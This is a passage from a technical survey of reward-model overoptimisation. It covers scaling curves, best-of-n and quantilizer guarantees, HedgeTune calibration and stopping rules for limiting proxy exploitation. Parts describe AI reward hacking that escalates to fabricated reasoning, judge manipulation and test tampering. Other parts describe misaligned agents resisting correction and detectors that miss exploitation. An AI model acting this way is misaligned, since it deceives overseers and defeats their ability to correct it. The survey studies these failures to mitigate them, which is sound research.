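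*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that removing the penalty made training collapse when rewards were rare. But its models started from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to their own recent behaviour, so the result is better evidence for keeping updates stable than for staying close to a base distribution. A penalty also doesn't reliably prevent a model from exploiting a poor proxy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 while training a model to score well with a weaker AI judge. Exploitation, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. Dropping a small penalty may therefore remove little protection in practice, but it also removes the only part of the objective that designers could have used to limit the model's total distance from the base distribution.

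### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes search on a very large scale. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on it, and about 88 hours later a group of around 10,000 had proved that the equations can do so under a smooth outside force. The work took about 130 billion output tokens, and checking the proof in the proof language Lean took another 17 hours. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

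If the agents had worked independently and each attempt had taken a million tokens, this would have been 130,000 attempts, or 17 bits of selection, far less than the 30 bits of the one-in-a-billion task. But the agents shared their results, and OpenAI selected among them repeatedly. Its staff gave different groups different versions of the question. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. Selection at several stages multiplies, so the total could be well above 17 bits.

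The starting point was also unusually good. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI considers much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. A model trained only to imitate ordinary human writing would have had a far smaller s. The result shows that search can do hard science, but it gives little support to the idea that mild selection from a human-like base distribution would have been enough. A wrong proof also does no damage and Lean rejects it, two advantages that Yudkowsky's example of destroying the world's GPUs lacks.

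## Finding the turning point by measurement

Designers who can score some outputs by the true objective can look for the turning point directly. They apply selection at several strengths, average the true scores at each one, and choose the strength with the highest average. This works best for outputs that someone can judge without acting on them, such as written answers.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

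By 2022 researchers had often seen strong optimisation of a reward model backfire, but human judgements cost too much for them to measure the effect closely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. The base distribution came from a GPT-3 model trained on human demonstrations.

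They optimised the answers against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the results, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence in nats:

Best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α mostly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The turning point is where the gold score's slope is zero.

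| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point (d) | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the turning point | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is back to zero | 4 times the best KL | 7.4 times the best KL |

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or an n of about 147. The gain at the peak is one standard deviation of the gold score. The formulas also show how much gain is lost by missing the peak.

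| KL, compared with the best | n in this example | Share of the best gain: best-of-n | Share of the best gain: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 6 | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 19 | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 147 | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 8,100 | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 24 million | 0% | 61% |

For best-of-n the peak is very broad, so a designer who measures it roughly loses little. If they choose an n seven or eight times too small, they lose only 9% of the gain.

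Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so bigger reward models tolerated more optimisation. The size of the model writing the answers mattered much less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL.

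These curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look quite different. One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
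| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score rises, falls and rises again. It is also wrong at the end, where it is higher for the pothole than for the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves show where the proxy diverges from the gold model, but not where the gold model diverges from what people want.

### What later measurements changed

*Direct alignment* methods train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when success is measured by GPT-4's preferences. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The evidence that success rises and then falls therefore seems stronger than the evidence for either formula.

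Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found the best n for each using 128 prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. The gain at the peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm itself fitted almost as well.

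Their theory explains the slow growth. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the designers have C comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. Then no system with a budget of K nats can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pC)})

C comparisons cover at most 2C answers, of which about 2pC are relevant. The best of that many draws from a bell curve is only a limited distance above average, so optimising beyond ln(1 + 2pC) nats can't raise that limit, and ten times as much data raises the useful budget by at most about 2.3 nats. Since p is unknown in practice, the rule is better for adjusting a budget after collecting more data than for setting the initial one.

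The bound that Aouad and colleagues derive doesn't locate a turning point either. They prove that an ideal proxy, the best estimate of true value that the comparisons allow, nearly achieves it. With that proxy, the expected true value always equals the expected proxy score, so extra optimisation is wasted but does no harm. The decline in true value comes from the faults of real reward models, and designers still have to measure it.

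### Does the curve turn only once?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate the best strength from a list of outputs with both proxy and true scores. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u in the base distribution, from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the average true reward of best-of-n is

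f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Their main theorem says that as optimisation strength rises, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. A search for the best setting would then be easy, because there could be no second peak further along. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The true reward has an upper and a lower limit.
- A stronger setting favours high percentiles more. For any two settings, the stronger one's density divided by the weaker one's rises with u.
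- When the setting increases slightly, the proportional change in density also rises with u.

Best-of-n satisfies the conditions on density. So does *best-of-Poisson*, a variant the paper introduces, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples and keeps the best. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy percentile. The theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n.

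If the theorem holds, the curve has one of four shapes.

| Name | As strength rises, the true reward |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | keeps falling |

Khalaf and colleagues predict the shape from the slope of r at the lowest and highest percentiles. The slope at the top determines what happens at very large n, but the slope at the bottom is less informative. If r rises by 0.1 over the lowest 1% of outputs and then falls steadily by 0.5 over the rest, the true reward still declines from n = 1 onwards.

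The theorem itself is false as stated. Take the true reward

r(u) = u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³

which meets all the conditions. It rises up to about the 42nd percentile, falls until the 86th and then rises again. Best-of-n gives an average of 0.139 at n = 1, 0.148 at n = 2, 0.140 at n = 10 and 0.146 at n = 100, so the curve turns twice. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the setting.

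A weaker version does hold for best-of-n. Integrating by parts gives the slope of the curve as

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) · (−ln u) · uⁿ du

Here the part that depends on the true reward stays fixed as n changes, so the same result applies. It implies that f(n), the curve for best-of-n, changes direction no more often than r, the true reward as a function of proxy percentile. If r rises and then falls, f(n) has at most one peak. Designers can roughly check the shape of r by plotting true scores against proxy percentiles, although the plot is least reliable among the few samples at the top, which matter most at large n.

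### The best n and HedgeTune

At a turning point f′(n) is zero, which Khalaf and colleagues write as

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Increasing n moves probability from outputs below the percentile e^(−1/n) to outputs above it. This boundary is at about the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. At the best n, the true reward lost below the boundary equals the true reward gained above it.

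In one of their examples, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. The average true reward is highest when n is the square root of 12 × 13, or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 do equally well. If the best possible output is worth 1, the average is 0.19 with no selection, 0.68 at the best n and 0.27 at n = 100.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the same point from data:

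1. Collect outputs from the base distribution and score each one with both the proxy and the true objective.
2. Replace the proxy scores with percentiles.
3. For a trial setting, add up the terms of the equation over the samples. The total shows whether a slightly stronger setting would raise or lower the average true reward.
4. Adjust the setting with a standard root-finding method, such as repeatedly halving an interval, until the total is zero.
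5. For best-of-n, round to the nearest whole number.

Best-of-Poisson uses the same procedure with a different formula. Soft best-of-n has no simple formula for its density, so the algorithm simulates many sets of n samples and searches for the temperature at which true reward and percentile no longer rise together, on average, within those sets. Khalaf and colleagues warn that this case is harder and can be numerically unstable. In every case, HedgeTune needs only the scores, not access to the language model.

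A total of zero can also mark the bottom of a curve that falls and then rises, or the lower of two peaks. Designers can guard against this by using the same data to calculate f(n) for every n in their range and choosing the n with the highest result. This takes more computation but doesn't depend on the theorem.

Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments.

| | Artificial proxy | Trained proxies |
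|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post | 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts |
| Model writing them | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 1.4B, tuned to follow instructions |
| True objective | A reward model's score | AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences |
| Proxy | The true score, with the order reversed at the top | Pythia models with 44 million parameters |

In the artificial case, the proxy was exact except among the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of outputs, where better outputs got lower scores. The experiment covered n up to 1,000 and measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%. As expected, this rate rose and then fell for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and HedgeTune found the peaks. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its best temperature did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50.

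For the more realistic case, they trained proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% label noise, and four random seeds per run. Where the true reward rose and then fell, an ordinary search over settings found the best n for best-of-n and the best rate for best-of-Poisson. Soft best-of-n at the right temperature reached the peak and stayed there as n grew. Some proxies conflicted with the true objective from the start, and for those the best setting was no optimisation.

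HedgeTune needs true scores, but only once for each proxy and base distribution. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger AI judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. This calibrates one proxy against another, so any error they share goes unnoticed, as the pothole answer would have. The calibration also becomes less precise at large n, because about 63% of best-of-n's choices come from the top 1/n of the base distribution. With 12,600 samples and n = 100, most of the estimate depends on about 126 of them.

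### Starting weak and raising the strength

Without true scores in advance, designers might start with a setting so weak that the system does nothing useful, then strengthen it a little at a time until it does the task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider this for an agent that maximises

goal score − μ × impact

where impact measures how different the world is from one in which nobody had switched the agent on. With a very large μ the agent does nothing. The designers lower μ gradually until the agent takes some action that improves its goal score, and stop there.

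*Attainable utility preservation*, a method developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, has a similar adjustable setting. It penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing, and multiplies the penalty by a weight λ. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that, with suitable scaling, changing the units of those other goals leaves the penalised reward unchanged, so designers don't have to reset λ. They still have to choose it, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, criticise the method for offering no principled way to do so. Their approach raises the weight after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, which suits failures that people can see and tolerate.

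Stopping at the first useful action is safe only if a useful action appears before a harmful one. A small example shows when this happens. Suppose the agent can do nothing, carry out a modest plan with a gain of 6 and a penalty of 2, or carry out a drastic plan with a gain of 10. The table gives the weights at which it makes each choice, for three possible penalties on the drastic plan.

| Penalty on the drastic plan | Does nothing | Modest plan | Drastic plan |
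|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 3 | 0.5 to 3 | Below 0.5 |
| 4 | Above 3 | 2 to 3 | Below 2 |
| 3 | Above 3.3 | Never | Below 3.3 |

As the weight falls, the agent first adopts the plan with the most gain per unit of penalty. The approach therefore assumes that some acceptable plan beats every harmful plan on that ratio. In the last row, no acceptable plan does, so lowering the weight more carefully will not help. The middle row has a narrow safe range, which a designer who lowered the weight from 3.5 to 1.75 in one step would miss.

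Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might take a million steps through settings where the agent does nothing, then skip the safe range with the next step. They consider it a more serious problem that a safe range may not exist. Once people notice that the agent has acted, the news may affect economic policy or the development of AI, so even a modest action might count as high impact.

Quantilizers don't have this kind of jump. Halving q at most doubles the probability of each action, so it at most doubles the expected hidden harm. Doubling n in best-of-n has the same bound. If designers know that the expected harm at one setting is well within their limit, they can halve q or double n without harm suddenly exceeding that limit. They can't assume this with a penalised maximiser, because a tiny change in the weight can make it switch to a completely different plan.

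### Harm that starts suddenly

The most direct evidence of sudden jumps comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies across four simulations (road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They strengthened optimisation mainly by using larger neural networks, with sizes spanning a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks lowered true reward with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour, which they call a *phase transition*.

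In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars made no progress. The insulin simulation showed no such sharp transition. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but raised the cost of treatment.

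Ordinary warning signs helped little. In most cases the proxy and the true reward stayed positively correlated even as the agent exploited the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored a detector by how often it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every reported detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Distance from trusted behaviour, which KL also measures, was therefore an unreliable guide to harm.

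The result also depended on how the optimiser was strengthened. In the Atari game, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an initial period in which both rewards rose. A designer who varied only network size would have missed the decline.

The best-of-n curves look much smoother, partly because of how best-of-n works. Suppose an exploit makes up the top thousandth of the base distribution by proxy score. Best-of-n picks it 1% of the time at n = 10, 10% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000, so the harm builds up over a wide range of n. A larger network that discovers the same exploit can start using it every time. Averaging over prompts smooths the curves further. On the riddle alone, the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 between n = 10 and n = 30.

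More recent work gives reasons to expect capable models to develop new kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to broader misbehaviour, including hiding their intentions. It describes an escalation from padding answers to fabricating reasoning, then manipulating the judge, and finally tampering with the tests. A curve measured while a model only pads its answers is therefore little help in predicting when it might start tampering. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that their formulas may fail once models can manipulate the proxy deliberately.

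The smooth results therefore support strengthening an optimiser gradually when its strength is set by how strongly it selects from a fixed base distribution. They offer much less support when designers strengthen it by training a larger model or training for longer.

### Disasters too rare to sample

Both approaches can miss a disaster that is rare in the base distribution. Suppose designers label M outputs from that distribution and find no disasters. If the true rate were 3/M, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so at the usual 95% confidence they can rule out only higher rates. A q-quantilizer can multiply the rate by 1/q, which gives an upper limit of

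3/(M·q)

Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers per prompt. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer uses only the top 1% of these, or 126 answers. Even if all 126 are clean, they can't rule out a rate below 3/126, so the limit is 2.4%.

An unseen disaster of this kind could make the measured turning point meaningless. If true values otherwise follow a bell curve, choosing from the top 1% with a perfect proxy gains 2.7 standard deviations on average. A 2.4% chance of an outcome about 110 standard deviations below average would cancel that gain, and the measured curve would not show the loss.

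Turning the formula round gives the number of clean labels that designers need for a given tolerance.

| Tolerable rate of disaster | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 1 in a million | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

Choosing which outputs to label can lower the upper limit on the disaster rate. Scoring 1.26 million outputs with the proxy, which costs little, and labelling only the top 12,600 cuts the limit for q = 0.01 from 2.4% to 0.024%. Each time q is halved, half of the labels become irrelevant and the limit doubles. Pooling prompts also helps. Across all 800 prompts, Khalaf and colleagues had about 10 million scored answers, enough to show that the average disaster rate at q = 0.01 was below 0.003% if none were disastrous. But those scores came from a reward model. Human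 labels at a dollar each would cost $10 million, and the labellers would also have to be able to recognise a disaster.

The same arithmetic applies when designers strengthen an optimiser gradually during use. To show that a setting causes disasters at most once in 10,000 decisions, they must observe about 30,000 decisions without one, then repeat this at the next setting. If the real rate is exactly one in 10,000, they should expect three disasters in 30,000 decisions. Testing in a simulation avoids the damage, but only from disasters that the simulation can reproduce.

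## Setting strength without knowing where the proxy fails

When failures are too rare to sample or too subtle to label, designers must choose an optimiser's strength without knowing where the proxy fails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate that point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a firm limit on optimisation.

Training never produces a model that fully satisfies even its proxy, because data, computing power and model size are all finite. The true objective has no formula, so the proxy's error has none either, and nobody can say which of them has the heavier tail. That comparison largely decides whether hard selection helps or harms. Human preferences have many aspects that a proxy leaves out, so the paper calls a thin-tailed error unlikely and the harmful case a "plausible default". It adds that a capable agent with the wrong goal has reasons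 to resist correction, since staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Optimising past the point where the proxy fails might then be irreversible.

People can't write down what makes an answer helpful, but they can often recognise a helpful answer, and HedgeTune uses such judgements to find a turning point. The claim therefore holds best for rare failures and for harms that labellers miss. The theorems about tails describe what happens as selection becomes unlimited. They don't show how much selection causes harm, so even someone who knew that the tail was heavy wouldn't know where to stop.

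Whether an unknown breaking point justifies a firm limit on strength depends on whether passing it can be undone. A developer who draws too many samples from a chatbot gets worse answers but can go back to drawing fewer, so not knowing the breaking point is a reason to test different settings. The case for a firm limit is much stronger for an agent that might prevent its developers from turning its strength back down.

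### What a safety margin requires

The paper suggests that developers could stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's size so that it can't optimise beyond a certain point. It gives no rule for how early to stop or how small the model should be. Setting a margin seems to require knowing where the proxy fails. Stopping at 4 nats leaves no margin if the proxy fails at 2, and may give up much of the available gain if it fails at 12. Restricting size has the same problem. Pan and colleagues had to run an experiment to find the network size above which their traffic agents began to do harm.

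Designers can still set a limit if they are willing to put odds on the breaking point. Suppose each nat is worth 1 unit until the system passes that point, which wipes out the gain and causes a further loss of L. If the point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 nats, stopping at x nats has an expected value of

x·(1 − x/10) − L·x/10

This is highest at x = 5 − L/2. With no further loss, the designers should stop at 5 nats. With a loss of 8 they should stop at 1 nat, and with a loss of 10 or more they shouldn't optimise at all. The argument therefore still supports a limit, but the size of that limit depends on the odds and the loss, which have to be assumed because the argument doesn't determine them.

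### Distance does not rank danger

A system that stays closer to the base distribution can have a more inflated proxy score, so designers who treat the closer system as safer may choose the wrong one. Wahi (2026) gives a small example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Three outputs are equally likely under the base distribution and all are worth nothing, but the proxy mistakenly gives the second a score of 1. One system produces the first output 70% of the time and the other two 15% each. It is 0.280 nats from the base distribution, and its average score exceeds its true value by 0.15. Another system raises the second output from 33% to 40% at the expense of the third. It is only 0.013 nats from the base distribution, but its average score exceeds its true value by 0.40.

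In a second example, Wahi compares two proxies for the same five outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the commonest one. The average true value under best-of-n is as follows.

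| n | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Best-of-8 is the best setting for proxy A and a disastrous one for proxy B, where any selection does harm.

Distance from the base distribution does give some information. Wahi proves that if one set of possible systems contains another, the worst overestimate in the larger set is at least as bad as in the smaller one. Raising a single method's budget therefore never improves its worst case, but this result doesn't help compare different methods. For any method, if the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, moving d nats from the base distribution adds at most M·√(d/2) to the average overestimate. At 2 nats, or roughly best-of-19, this limit reaches M. The average can't rise by more than M anyway, so the bound adds no information at that strength or beyond.

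Designers could distinguish the two proxies beforehand by checking each one's correlation with the true value across the base distribution. The correlation is 0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B.

### A guarantee from the correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guarantee from this correlation. The guarantee limits the damage no matter where the proxy fails, much as the k/q bound does when designers know the average hidden cost.

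The derivation starts by rescaling the proxy score S and the true value T so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base distribution. Their correlation r is then the mean of S·T. The part of the score that the true value doesn't account for is S − rT, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base distribution.

Now let an optimiser change the probabilities from B to P. Because the remainder averages 0 under B, its average under P depends only on what has changed:

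Σ P·(S − rT) = Σ B·(P/B − 1)·(S − rT)

The right-hand side is the average, under B, of a product of two quantities that each average 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The variance of the density ratio P/B is the chi-squared divergence, χ², so

average S − r·(average T) ≤ √((1 − r²)·χ²)

Rearranging gives the guarantee, with both gains in standard deviations:

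true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r

A q-quantilizer has a density ratio of 1/q on a fraction q of the base distribution and 0 elsewhere, so its χ² is 1/q − 1. The table assumes that proxy scores are normally distributed and r is 0.9. The last column gives the actual gain if score and true value are jointly normal.

| q | Proxy gain | √((1 − r²)·χ²) | Guaranteed true gain | Gain in the bell-curve case |
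|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.90 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.34 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

The guarantee peaks near q = 0.2 and turns negative below about 0.04. As q shrinks, the penalty grows roughly as 1/√q, much faster than the proxy gain. A better proxy allows stronger selection, and at a correlation of 0.99 the best q is about 0.03. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is below about 0.60, no quantilizer has a positive guarantee.

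A negative guarantee means that harm is possible, not that it is likely. At q = 0.01, the correlation alone is consistent with any true gain from a loss of nearly two standard deviations to a large improvement. With Wahi's proxy A, the guarantee for best-of-8 is 0.88 standard deviations and the actual gain is 1.09. For best-of-100, the guarantee is −0.38 and the actual result is a loss of 0.05.

Designers can measure the proxy gain and the divergence of a finished system, so only the correlation is unknown. They also have to rule out actions that the base distribution never takes, because those actions make the divergence infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guarantee can be too pessimistic to use. In some environments it never rises above zero, even though a policy exists that improves both the proxy and the true reward.

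### How well anyone can know the correlation

If scores and true values follow bell curves, 400 labelled samples are enough to estimate a correlation of 0.9 to within about 0.02. That is far fewer than the millions of labels it can take to rule out a rare disaster. But the correlation is this easy to estimate only if rare events contribute little to the variance.

Suppose one action in a million does a hidden harm of 1,000 standard deviations. This adds 1 (a millionth of 1,000²) to the variance of the true value, doubling it. The real correlation is then 0.64 instead of 0.9, and the guarantee at q = 0.2 is about −0.2. A sample of 400 has a 1 in 2,500 chance of including that action. The density ratio would be more useful here, because a quantilizer with q = 0.2 makes the action at most five times as likely and adds at most 0.004 standard deviations of expected harm. But someone who had never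 seen the action couldn't make that calculation either.

When an agent acts over many steps, the guarantee also requires designers to measure divergence by comparing how often the agent and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there. Training methods for language models usually compare only the choices at each step, which is easier. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on this per-step comparison can guarantee an improvement. In their insulin simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by the per-step measure, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

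They compared the two kinds of penalty in five tasks, three of them from Pan and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with chi-squared penalties.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on each step's choices | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
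| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes (small grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same method |

The penalty on situations and actions beat the base policy in all four multi-step tasks. In the chatbot task, the two penalties are the same because the chatbot gives a single response. But the results for each method use the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward. They show that a good weight exists, and give less evidence that designers could find it from the correlation alone.

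### Stopping at an angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training. A policy is a list of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and a reward function is a list of what each of those choices is worth. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the policy's total reward. Both lists are vectors, so any two reward functions have an angle between them, which the researchers measure after removing differences that can't affect the agent's choices. At 0° the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

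Training first moves the policy in the direction that most increases the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°, both rise. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, for example when its probability of taking some action has fallen to zero. It can then only move along the edge, and the proxy reward may keep rising while the true reward falls.

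Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. A true reward at an angle of up to θ from the proxy could fall if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ

Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. This threshold is 17% of the fastest rate when θ is 10°, 50% when θ is 30°, and 87% when θ is 60°. If we treat the correlation r as cos θ, then sin θ is √(1 − r²), the same factor that appears in the correlation guarantee.

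Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, including grids and random networks of up to 512 situations. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would still rise. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the world, and was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

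The researchers built both rewards themselves, so they could calculate the angle. In practice, designers would have to estimate it from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind the proxy. An overestimate loses reward unnecessarily, while an underestimate can be as bad as having no stopping rule. The angle is also harder to estimate than a correlation, because it covers everything the agent could do, including behaviour that the base distribution rarely or never shows.

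### Preparing for the worst true objective

Many true objectives can have the same correlation with a given proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train an agent for the worst of them. They calculate which of these objectives the current policy would do worst on, improve the policy on that objective, and repeat.

This gives a tighter guarantee. Split the rescaled true value into rS, the part that the proxy predicts, and an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If g is the proxy gain, selection raises the first part by exactly r·g. The second part is uncorrelated with the score, so it can respond only to the component of the density ratio that doesn't vary linearly with the score. That component has a variance of χ² − g². Therefore

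true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

For r = 0.9 and bell-curve scores, this gives 0.64 at q = 0.2, 0.18 at q = 0.05 and −1.78 at q = 0.01. It is only slightly better than the earlier guarantee, and both are positive at exactly the same settings. A quantilizer does worst when the true objective drops sharply at the cutoff, because the failures then lie among the actions it keeps.

The formula also shows that very mild selection can be safe without any knowledge of where the proxy fails. Best-of-2 has a density ratio of 2u at percentile u, which is linear. If designers use the percentile as the proxy score, χ² − g² is zero, so the penalty vanishes. The true gain is then exactly r/√3, or 0.52 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.9, whatever the shape of the error. For best-of-3 and above, the ratio is no longer linear, and the true gain depends on where the errors lie.

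In five environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Its average reward was also higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations. A second version assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features. This version is easier to inspect, because designers can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy is most vulnerable to. Both versions take r as an input, and designers can enter a lower value to guard against overestimating the correlation, but they still have to decide how low to go.

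### Penalising disagreement

Using a single correlation means trusting the proxy equally everywhere. Several methods instead try to identify individual unreliable scores by checking where different models disagree.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward when several copies of the agent's value estimate disagree or when human ratings of the same action vary. The method assumes that the proxy's average error is no larger than some increasing function of these two kinds of disagreement. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods. Safety violations stayed near zero with 10% to 30% noise in the ratings. But the three raters were simulated, so the tests don't show whether real people disagree where a proxy is wrong.

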